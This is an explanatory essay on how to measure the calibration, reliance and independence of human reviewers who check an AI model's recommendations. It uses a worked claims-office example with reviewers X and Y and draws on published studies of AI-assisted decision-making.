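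With a few dozen ratings, the calibration curve is mostly noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reviewer gives 40 ratings, eight each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence. In a group of eight where the true rate is about 80%, the observed share has a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Chance alone would give this reviewer an expected calibration error of about 11 points on average. Reducing the margin of error for such a group to 10 points takes about 60 ratings, or about 300 across all five groups, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 250 per group.

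In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected 40 ratings from each participant. They calculated the AUC for each person but calibration errors only for whole groups, because the individual data were too sparse.

Average confidence minus the share of right decisions is a more realistic measure to report for a single reviewer. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is still about 12 percentage points after 40 ratings and falls below 6 only after about 200. The measure can also hide errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on hard cases and underconfidence on easy ones.

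### Reviewers who only click accept or reject

Most review software doesn't prompt reviewers to state their confidence. If we treat "accept" as a stated probability of 1 and "reject" as 0, the Brier score is just the error rate, 0.07 for X. From a click, we learn only whether the evidence of error exceeded the reviewer's threshold.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, pooled clicks to get more information from them. They showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual question and its confidence in that answer, and asked them to click "Correct" or "Wrong" on each of 50 trials. The dots on the screen gave no clue to whether the answer was right, so only the AI's confidence could help. For each confidence level, the researchers compared the share of "Correct" clicks with how often the AI was right.

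This method assumes that people who think an answer is 80% likely to be right will accept it 80% of the time. A sensible reviewer would accept it every time, and the method would count that as a 20-point error. The assumption caused little error in the experiment, because at most confidence levels the AI was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In an office where most recommendations are between 80% and 99% likely to be right, a good reviewer who lacks other evidence will accept nearly all of them, and the clicks will be almost no guide to the reviewer's beliefs. Even in the experiment, the data from 50 trials per person were so noisy that the researchers drew the calibration curves from a statistical model fitted to everyone's data.

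An office would do better to ask for a probability on a random tenth of cases. Another option that takes little effort is to offer four buttons instead of two, so that reviewers accept or reject and also mark themselves sure or unsure. If they are right more often when sure, their confidence has some resolution. The buttons can't test calibration unless the form defines "sure", for instance as "at least 90% likely to be right".

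### Repeating the model's probability

Suppose the model in the claims office displays a probability with each recommendation. It shows 98% on 500 claims and is right on 490 of them, and shows 82% on the other 500 and is right on 410. Reviewer V accepts every recommendation and types the model's probability into the confidence box.

V's calibration error is zero. V also has an AUC of 0.72, because V has copied the model's resolution along with its calibration. On every measure so far V looks like a competent judge of their own work, yet the office would get the same 900 right decisions and the same probabilities if V stayed at home. (In practice a copier would often inherit the model's faults too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.)

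A quick check is to compare V's Brier score with that of the model's own probabilities. The difference is exactly zero, though this comparison doesn't fully measure what a reviewer adds beyond the model. To learn whether V has any judgment to contribute, the office has to record V's answer and confidence before showing V the model's.

A study of AI-assisted review should ask for reviewers' confidence before they see the AI's conclusion and again afterward, on every case. The experiment in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* recorded a first diagnosis and confidence before revealing the AI's conclusion, but participants who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case, so any boost in their confidence went unrecorded. This could matter, because radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification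 and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output and their classification in only 9.7%. No group reread the mammograms without AI, so rereading may explain some of the changes.

The most informative cases are those where the reviewer's first answer differs from the model's recommendation. Suppose reviewers R and S each initially disagree with the model on 100 claims. Exactly one side is right on each claim, and the model is right on 60. Each reviewer says they are sure on 40 of the claims.

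| | Right when sure (of 40) | Right when unsure (of 60) | Right final decisions if they hold firm only when sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 28 | 12 | 76 |
| S | 16 | 24 | 52 |

Reviewers R and S are equally accurate and, on average, equally confident. Either would make 60 right decisions by giving way every time. R would make 16 more by using their confidence to decide when to give way, while S would do better to ignore theirs.

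In an experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Whether keeping their own answer helps people depends on whether they resemble R or S. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, lay participants chose a different answer from the model's on 18% of multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

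However, *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed a weakness in recording confidence first. In the study, 270 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to the well-calibrated model of the hard case. Participants were right on about 64% without help.

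Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, average confidence in final decisions was within 3.0 points of the AI's average, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. Across all participants, confidence in first answers, stated before seeing the AI's view of a case, was also closer to the AI's average in the middle stage than at the start, and part of this shift remained after the AI was removed. The correlation between confidence and accuracy across people was weak at the start (0.17) and then almost disappeared (0.06 and 0.03). Three quarters of participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made their calibration worse.

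No group worked through all 120 cases without AI, so practice or a drift towards average ratings could explain some of the change. Even so, when reviewers have worked with a model for months, it may still influence the confidence they record before seeing its output. A block of cases without AI gives a cleaner baseline.

### What assistance does to confidence

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Their 27 participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before any help, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing its explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81, while accuracy slipped to 48.8%. The rise in confidence was small, and because a rating out of 5 isn't a probability, these ratings can't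 show how well calibrated the participants were at any stage. Explanations can also improve accuracy. When the researchers gave 80 other people logic questions from law school admission tests, those who saw the model's explanation got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answer.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), people overestimated their scores on 20 logic questions by nearly four questions, both with and without ChatGPT. The study promised its 452 participants a small payment for accurately estimating their own score. Those with ChatGPT thought they had 17.1 right and had 13.3. Those without it thought they had 13.6 right and had 9.7. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally poorly in both groups (AUCs of 0.62 and 0.61). Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*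 is based on this research, but its title attributes the overestimation to AI even though the control group overestimated about as much. An earlier study by the same team found more overestimation among AI users, but it compared them with another team's older sample, which is weaker evidence than a control group recruited at the same time with the same incentive.

Other results also don't show a general loss of calibration. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people were overconfident with or without access to language models, but those with access were better calibrated. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students' confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 after they used a model, compared with 6.1 in the control group. Their greater confidence was justified, since 91.2% of their lists of five possible diagnoses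 included the right one, compared with 47.1% in the control group.

People are less reliable about how much they use AI. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) predicted that they would use it on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but people used it on 47%. An office shouldn't rely on reviewers' own reports of how often they consult the model.

The problem is clearer in people's confidence in a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people read answers from three language models, with varying explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers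 from wrong ones. The researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the amount of overconfidence wouldn't carry over to ordinary use. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording, such as "I am not sure", matched the internal probability, both calibration and AUC improved. People's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

Experience with a model can correct such misjudgments when people learn the right answers. Li and Steyvers told participants after every click whether they had been right, and those working with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also tested people without that feedback. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that had argued for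 the right answer in every earlier conversation, or for the wrong one in every earlier conversation. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Each person had only five conversations, and these percentages measure how often the AI persuaded people, not how well their stated confidence matched their results. Still, reviewers in a claims office seldom learn the correct answer, so their situation is closer to that of the participants without feedback.

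## Agreement, overrides and reliance on the model

Researchers can count how often an AI persuaded people only if they know what those people thought beforehand. Most organisations don't know what their reviewers thought before seeing the AI's recommendations, so they report how often final decisions match those recommendations. At least a dozen other measures exist of how people use a model's advice, and they differ mainly in the information needed to calculate them.

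### Measures based on final decisions

The agreement rate and the override rate add up to 100%, and any office can calculate them from its files. For both X and Y, the agreement rate is 95% and the override rate is 5%.

If the office also learns the correct answers, it can sort the final decisions into four groups. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call them correct adherence (accepting a right recommendation), wrong adherence, correct overriding and wrong overriding. For both X and Y, the counts are 890, 60, 40 and 10. In a task with two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right answer, so

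share of right final decisions = model's accuracy + share of correct overrides − share of wrong overrides.

Here that is 90% + 4% − 1% = 93%. In another example, from Schoeffer and colleagues, a model is right on 7 cases out of 10 and the reviewer overrides 3. The reviewer could end up with 4, 6, 8 or 10 right answers, depending on which 3 they override.

Many studies call accepting a wrong recommendation "over-reliance" and overriding a right one "under-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. By these definitions, X and Y each over-relied on 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and under-relied on 10 of the 900 right ones. But "over-reliance" is a poor name for what X did, because X would have made the same 60 mistakes without the model.

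Some studies merge the two rates into one score, the share of cases in which the person followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised this score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not override more of the wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. If a model is right most of the time, anything that makes people accept more of its advice, right and wrong alike, will raise the score.

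### Switch rate and weight of advice

Researchers need the reviewer's first answer to find out whether the model changed the reviewer's decision. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided, saw the advice, and could then revise their decision. For experiments without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers acceptance from a comparison group that worked without AI. The calculations below treat the first answer as D(0), although asking for it may change how people decide.

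The switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction, is the number of cases in which the reviewer changed to the model's answer, divided by the number in which their first answer differed from it. In a two-option task, this is the same as the reliance level. The switch rate is 200/250, or 0.80, for Y and 0/50, or 0, for X, so it distinguishes them, while the agreement rate does not.

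Experiments also find that agreement rates can be similar even when switch rates differ widely. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from panels of AI advisers. In one of the two conditions in which a panel of five was not unanimous, agreement averaged 90% on one task and 85% on another, while the switch rates were 74% and 38%.

Readers who compare switch rates across studies should check each study's denominator. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, describe the switch fraction as a share of initial disagreements, but later use the same term for a share of all recommendations. Dividing by all recommendations gives Y a rate of 0.20 instead of 0.80.

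For numerical answers, such as the amount to pay on a claim, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a reviewer's first figure is $4,000, the model recommends $6,000 and the reviewer settles on $5,500, the weight on the model's advice is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. A reviewer who ignores the advice gets 0 and one who adopts it gets 1.

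If the first answer equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Analysts have to leave these cases out, so an average weight describes only the cases that began with a disagreement. The weight can also be extreme when the first answer is close to the advice. A reviewer who starts at $5,990, sees a recommendation of $6,000 and settles on $6,050 gets a weight of 6, and a few such cases can dominate an average.

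Some versions of the formula, including the one in Campagner and colleagues' table, use absolute differences. A reviewer who moved from $4,000 to $3,000 after seeing advice of $6,000 would then score 0.5, the same as one who moved halfway towards the advice. The signed formula gives −0.5, because the reviewer moved away from the advice.

For accept-or-reject decisions, the weight is 1 if a reviewer who disagreed with the model switches to its answer and 0 if they don't, so its average is the reliance level. Neither measure uses the correct answer, so an office can't tell from Y's reliance level of 0.80 whether Y was right to switch.

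### The eight patterns

The first answer, the recommendation and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table sorts the 1,000 claims into these patterns, based on who was right in Y's 250 disagreements with the model (the model in 190, Y in 60).

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | What the reviewer did | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared mistake | 60 | 40 |
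| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Left a shared mistake* | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept their own mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to the right answer | 0 | 180 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched to the wrong answer | 0 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept their own right answer | 40 | 40 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Left a shared right answer* | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | 890 | 710 |

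*Impossible in a two-option task if reviewers never leave a shared answer.

The patterns also show how each reviewer would have done alone. Y's first answers were right on 710 + 60 = 770 claims, so Y gained 160 right answers by using the model, while X gained none. Some researchers measure only this gain, not reliance, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

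The assumption behind the asterisks usually holds, but there were exceptions in one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, in which orthopaedists looked for fractures on X-rays with an AI's help. They changed their answer after 24% of the AI's recommendations, but switched to the AI's answer after only 19%. Because there were only two options, the orthopaedists' first answer must have matched the AI's in the remaining 5% (about four cases, as there were only 84 readings), and they then changed it. The researchers suggest that people with little confidence in their own judgment may start to doubt the AI when it agrees with them.

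With three or more options, the reviewer's first answer and the model's answer can both be wrong but different. If the reviewer then chooses the right answer, the case has the same wrong–wrong–right pattern as one where the reviewer gives up a wrong answer they shared with the model.

Researchers have not agreed on names for the patterns. Raees and Papangelis set out three naming schemes, in which switching from a wrong answer to a right recommendation is "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". A high rate of over-reliance in a paper may therefore mean that people often corrected their mistakes by following the model's recommendations.

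### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use only the four patterns in which the first answer differs from the recommendation. If the reviewer and the model agreed from the start and the answer never changed, nobody can tell from it whether the reviewer relied on the model or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the same reason. Schemmer and colleagues then calculate two rates:

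- **Relative AI reliance**: among cases where the first answer was wrong and the recommendation right, the share in which the reviewer switched to the recommendation.
- **Relative self-reliance**: among cases where the first answer was right and the recommendation wrong, the share in which the reviewer kept their answer.

Both are best at 1. The next table puts them beside the simpler measures.

| Measure | Must know | X | Y |
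|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | A, D(1) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Override rate | A, D(1) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | A, D(1), T | 60/100 | 60/100 |
| Reliance level | A, D(0), D(1) | 0/50 = 0 | 200/250 = 0.80 |
| Relative AI reliance | All four | 0/10 = 0 | 180/190 = 0.95 |
| Relative self-reliance | All four | 40/40 = 1 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

X has a relative self-reliance of 1 and a relative AI reliance of 0. The 0 is based on only 10 of 1,000 claims, and its Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.28. Y's relative self-reliance of 0.67 has an interval from 0.54 to 0.77. If each had reviewed 100 claims with the same proportions, X's relative AI reliance would be based on one claim and Y's relative self-reliance on six.

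This problem is worse with better reviewers, because a reviewer who is seldom wrong when working alone produces few cases in which the model could have corrected them. Campagner and colleagues propose comparing odds over all cases instead, and argue that this gives a larger effective sample. For Y, the odds of switching to a wrong answer are 20 to 980 and the odds of holding on to a right one are 40 to 960, a ratio of 0.49. The standard 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.28 to 0.84, while the interval for Y's relative self-reliance, converted to the same scale, runs from 0.29 to 0.85. The larger denominators add essentially no precision, because the uncertainty still comes from the 20 and the 40.

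The two rates also need to be read together. Someone who switches on a random 30% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.70. The 0.70 looks respectable even though this person can't tell good advice from bad. Their two rates add up to 1, and only a sum above 1 means that a reviewer switches more often when the model is right. Y's sum is 1.61. X's sum is exactly 1 because X never switches, so only the first answers show X's ability.

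This check changes the interpretation of the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The researchers had selected the reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw which words had influenced it.

The group without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. This means that people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice almost as often, 28.1% of the time. They were reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong, although the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

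Explanations raised relative AI reliance to 38.9%, and relative self-reliance was 69.5%. Because the fall in self-reliance was not statistically significant, the researchers concluded that people weren't simply following more advice. But each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 11 points, which would be larger than the rise in AI reliance. Explanations may have helped people tell good advice from bad, but this experiment is too small to settle it, since each participant contributed only about four reviews to each rate.

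*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3 to 32.9 points compared with explanations based on features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6 points compared with no explanation. Reporting only one of these results would make the examples look either helpful or harmful.

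Schemmer and colleagues also define a yes-or-no standard: reliance is appropriate if the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Y meets it, with 930 right answers compared with 770 alone and 900 for the AI. X does not, because X already had 930 right answers alone. This is a sensible test of whether the model was useful to the reviewer, but an office shouldn't use it to decide whether X or Y is the better reviewer.

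### Separating bad judgment from bad luck

Suppose Y had no way to tell from the files which of the 250 disagreements the model was right about. Y would then do best to follow the model every time, since it was right on 190 of them. That policy would give Y a relative self-reliance of 0/60, and an evaluator would record 60 instances of over-reliance, even though following the model was a sensible decision in each case.

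Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to scoring by hindsight for this reason and point out that it can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But when researchers score each case by its outcome, they find that most losses came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

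An alternative is to compare the reviewer with an imaginary, rational one who sees the case, the reviewer's first answer and the model's recommendation, and knows how often each of those two answers is right on cases of that kind. The rational reviewer must choose one of the two answers without knowing how the individual case will turn out.

To see how it works, suppose that 60 of Y's disagreements concern claims with handwritten medical records, which the model often misreads. Y is right on 54 of these. On the other 190 disagreements, the model is right on 184. Together with the 710 claims on which both were right from the start, this gives four scores out of 1,000:

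- **Rational baseline**: the better of always following the model (900) and always keeping the first answer (770), which is 900.
- **Rational benchmark**: the score of the rational reviewer, who follows the model except on handwritten records. That is 710 + 184 + 54 = 948.
- **Benchmark at Y's reliance level**: the best possible score for someone who follows the model on 200 disagreements, as Y did. They would follow it on the 190 ordinary claims and on 10 handwritten ones, where it is right once in ten. That is 710 + 184 + 1 + 45 = 940.
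- **Actual performance**: Y's 930.

Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two losses, each measured against the possible gain over the baseline, here 948 − 900 = 48:

- reliance loss = (948 − 940)/48 = 0.17
- discrimination loss = (940 − 930)/48 = 0.21

The rational reviewer's reliance level is 190/250, or 0.76, so Y's 0.80 is slightly too high. Y loses 8 claims as a result, and 10 more by deferring to the model on the wrong claims. Telling Y that the model is less accurate than it looks might reduce the first loss, while telling Y about handwritten records could reduce both. The scores can also weight errors by seriousness instead of counting claims equally, so that wrongly rejecting a claimant matters more than making a needless payment.

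X comes out of this much better than on relative AI reliance. X's own answers beat the model's, so X's baseline is 930. If nothing in the files marked out the 10 claims on which X wrongly held firm, the rational benchmark is 930 as well, and X has lost nothing by never switching. (The formulas then divide by zero, so one has to report the losses in claims.)

This approach seems to account for the rejection of wrong recommendations, although Campagner and colleagues object that it does not. The rational reviewer keeps the first answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the recommendation, and discrimination loss includes actual reviewers' failures to do so.

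A more serious difficulty is finding out how often each side is right on "cases of that kind". Every insurance file and hotel review is different, so someone has to decide which ones count as alike. Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark in two ways. The upper version assumes the rational reviewer already knows the outcomes in the data, which reintroduces hindsight. For Y it would give 960, the score for picking the right side in all 250 disagreements. The lower version groups similar cases and checks the grouping on held-out data. Their main results use the upper version, and they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

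They used this method to reanalyse an experiment on law school admission questions by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was best, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss, meaning that they followed the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have helped them much.

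Another reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational reviewer did barely better than always following the AI. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people can add anything to an AI. An office could run the same check on its own reviewers. If the benchmark is hardly above the baseline, better reviewing can't add much accuracy.

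### High agreement with little influence

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four studies in which clinicians diagnosed a case, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The paper reports 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, though its group sizes add up to 314. Most of the AI systems were simulated, with accuracies between 70% and 80%.

| Study | Clinicians | Agreement rate | Recommendations that led to a switch to the AI's answer | Influence index |
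|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The influence index is the clinicians' agreement with the AI after seeing its advice minus their agreement before seeing it, with both figures corrected for chance agreement. The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same agreement rate but the highest and lowest influence index values.

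Most of the 71% agreement in the MRI result can be explained without the AI influencing the radiologists. Working alone, the radiologists were right on 79% of scans and the AI on 80%. On yes-or-no questions, two readers with these accuracies would give the same answer about 67% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.20).

The exact index values are somewhat uncertain. Results from seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays each can't establish much about orthopaedists in general. The MRI index is zero overall, but the same paper gives positive values, from 0.03 to 0.18, for every subgroup of MRI readers it examines, so it is safer to describe the effect as small than as absent. The gap between agreement and influence also appears in the large endoscopy study, where clinicians ended up agreeing with 81% of the advice but had switched to it in only 7% of cases.

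A model can also influence reviewers without improving their answers. In the X-ray study, the less confident orthopaedists had the highest influence index (0.46), yet slightly more of their changes worsened the answer than improved it.

### Does a low override rate mean that nobody is reviewing?

An auditor might say of a reviewer who accepts 99% of recommendations, "She almost never overrides, so she is not reviewing." The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

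1. She rarely changes what the model proposes.
2. The model makes many more mistakes than she overrides.
3. Anyone who examined the cases would notice those mistakes.
4. Anyone who noticed a mistake would override it.

The override rate depends on what counts as a change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a dataset for testing monitors of programming agents and had people review annotations a model had drafted. In one part, the reviewers reworded the main description in all 100 drafts but kept the model's choice of evidence in 64. Their override rate is 100% if rewording counts and 36% if only changes to the evidence count.

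In another part of the dataset, each of 500 drafts explained how a small alteration had changed a program's behaviour. Reviewers kept 486 of them (97.2%) without changing the meaning, which could look like rubber-stamping to an auditor. Sun and colleagues also had two people review the alterations independently, who agreed on 468 of the 500 (93.6%). They distinguish the two figures because the first compares people with the model and the second compares people with each other.

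Across the three parts of the dataset, the share of model output that reviewers kept ranged from 64% to 97%, while agreement between reviewers stayed between 92% and 94%. These figures make it more plausible that reviewers kept 97% of the drafts in one part because those drafts were good. The researchers had already matched each alteration to a test that passed before it and failed after it, which must have made the alteration easier to describe. The figures don't rule out that the drafts influenced the reviewers, because nobody recorded what the reviewers would have written without them.

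The auditor must know T to make the second claim. If only 1% of the model's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer with X's skill who weighs both kinds of mistake equally and uses the best threshold would override fewer than 2 in 1,000.

The third claim is wrong because looking for errors doesn't guarantee finding them. The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues researched every answer and still did no better than someone who accepted them all unread. Their override record would have shown an auditor that they missed errors, but not that they had failed to look for them.

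Y is a counterexample to the fourth. Y reached a different answer from the model on 250 claims, including 60 on which the model was wrong, but overrode it on only 50 claims in total. Y had opinions but can fairly be criticised for deferring too easily. Reviewers may also accept a recommendation they doubt because the software makes overriding slow, or because a manager reverses most overrides.

Outside evidence about errors makes the auditor's argument much stronger. If an audit establishes that the model was wrong on 100 of the reviewer's 1,000 cases and that her colleagues catch about 40% of such errors, the chance that a comparable reviewer would miss all 100 is 0.6 to the power 100, which is practically zero. Something is then wrong with her reviewing, although the cause may be a lack of skill or of authority to object rather than a lack of diligence.

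A normal override rate doesn't prove that someone is reviewing the cases either, since they could reach it by overriding a random 5% of the recommendations without opening a file.

### When override rates become targets

An organisation that has to show that its oversight is real might require reviewers to override a minimum share of recommendations. Suppose the claims office sets that minimum at 10%. X currently overrides 5%, so X has to find another 50 claims to override.

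If X meets the target honestly, by objecting on weaker evidence, the signal detection model predicts 62 correct overrides and 38 wrong ones. X would then have 924 right answers instead of 930 but would catch 62 of the model's 100 errors instead of 40. Where missed errors are much worse than needless overrides, this is an improvement. But X could also reach the same 10% override rate by overriding 50 more claims at random shortly before the deadline. On average, this would correct 3 wrong recommendations and overturn 47 right ones, leaving 886 right answers, fewer than the model gets alone.

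Some override targets lower accuracy however well people review. If the model is wrong on 1% of 1,000 claims and reviewers must override 5%, at most 10 of the 50 overrides can be right. Even a reviewer who found every error would get 960 answers right, against 990 for the model alone. In a two-option task, any required override rate above twice the model's error rate guarantees more wrong overrides than right ones. A target that was harmless when the office set it can exceed that threshold when the model improves.

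Managers may prefer a maximum override rate, since every override takes time and reduces the saving from automation. With a limit of 2%, X would override only the 20 most suspicious cases. The model predicts that about 18 of those overrides (90%) would be right, but X would let 82 of the 100 errors through and end up with 916 right answers.

Setting a minimum or maximum override rate also makes the rate less useful as a warning. If reviewers who have overridden 5% for months start overriding 9%, the model may have got worse or the claims may have changed, and someone should investigate. Reviewers who must override at least 10% will report roughly 10% before and after such a change.

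## What it means for a reviewer to be independent of the model

An override rate can't establish that a reviewer is independent of the model, partly because people use "independent" for several different properties. A reviewer can have one without another, so each needs its own name.

- **Procedural independence**: the reviewer recorded an answer before seeing the recommendation.
- **Causal independence**: the recommendation did not change the decision, so D(1) equals D(0).
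- **Statistical independence**: the reviewer and the model are not wrong on the same cases more often than chance predicts. If the model is wrong on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 20%, chance predicts that both are wrong on 2%.
- **Informational independence**: the reviewer's answer carries information about T that the model's output doesn't. Among cases with the same model output, the correct answer still varies with what the reviewer said.

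A reviewer can be procedurally or causally independent of the model on a single case, regardless of the right answer, T. Statistical and informational independence are patterns across many cases, and checking for them directly requires knowing T.

| Holds | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Causal | A reviewer records "accept", then sees the model's "reject" and switches to it. |
| Procedural | Statistical | A reviewer answers first, but learned the job from the same flawed textbook as the people whose past decisions trained the model. |
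| Procedural | Informational | A reviewer answers first by working through the same points formula as the model. |
| Causal | Statistical | X never changes a decision because of the model, but makes most of the same mistakes alone. |
| Informational | Causal | A reviewer corrects an answer because the model gives a sound reason, and still catches other errors the model makes. |
| Statistical | Informational | A reviewer decides every claim by tossing a coin. |

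Suppose a reviewer learned from a flawed textbook that eyelid surgery is always cosmetic, when it sometimes restores a patient's field of vision. The reviewer rejects claims for the surgery before looking at the model's recommendation. The model rejects them too, because it learned from the decisions of people who had read the same book. A manager would see two separate judgments in agreement, and both would be wrong for the same reason. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?* that people's opinions can be statistically dependent even if nobody influenced anybody else, because something else, such as evidence they all saw, may have affected them all.

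A model might give a sound reason to reject an insurance claim, such as that the treatment took place two days after the policy expired. A reviewer who had overlooked the date checks it, finds that the model is right and changes "accept" to "reject". The new decision is not causally independent of the model, and the model's influence improved it.

Statistical independence also depends on which of the reviewer's answers we count. Y's first answers were wrong on 230 of the 1,000 claims. The model was also wrong on 40 of those, compared with the 23 expected by chance. Y's final decisions were wrong on only 70 claims, but the model was also wrong on 60 of those, compared with the 7 expected by chance. X's final decisions overlap with the model's errors to the same extent. X would have made those 60 mistakes anyway, whereas Y made 20 of them by giving up a right answer.

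### Errors that escape both

Suppose the claims office hides the model's recommendation from the reviewer, and a third person examines any claim on which the two differ. A wrong recommendation then goes undetected only if the reviewer makes the same mistake. If the model is wrong on 10% of claims and the reviewer would make the same mistake half the time, multiplying the two rates gives undetected errors on 5% of claims, but this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's.

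To see what goes wrong, let *m(x)* be the chance that the model is wrong on case *x*, and *r(x)* the chance that the reviewer, working alone, would miss such an error. Neither sees the other's answer, so on any particular case the chance that the error escapes is *m(x)* × *r(x)*. The overall escape rate is the average of this product over all cases, written E[*mr*]. The covariance of *m* and *r* measures whether they tend to be high on the same cases:

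Cov(m, r) = E[(m − E[m]) × (r − E[r])] = E[mr] − E[m] × E[r]

Rearranging gives

escape rate = E[m] × E[r] + Cov(m, r).

Multiplying the two average rates is therefore correct only if the covariance is zero. Now suppose that half the claims are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy claims | Hard claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Reviewer would miss the error | 20% | 80% | 50% |
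| Error escapes both | 0.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% |

The covariance is ½ × (−0.08) × (−0.30) + ½ × 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024, which accounts for the difference between 5% and 7.4%. In a batch of 1,000 claims, the model makes 10 errors on easy claims and 90 on hard ones. The reviewer misses 2 of the 10 and 72 of the 90, for a total of 74 out of 100. The reviewer's 50% miss rate is an average over all claims, but the model's errors are mostly on the hard ones.

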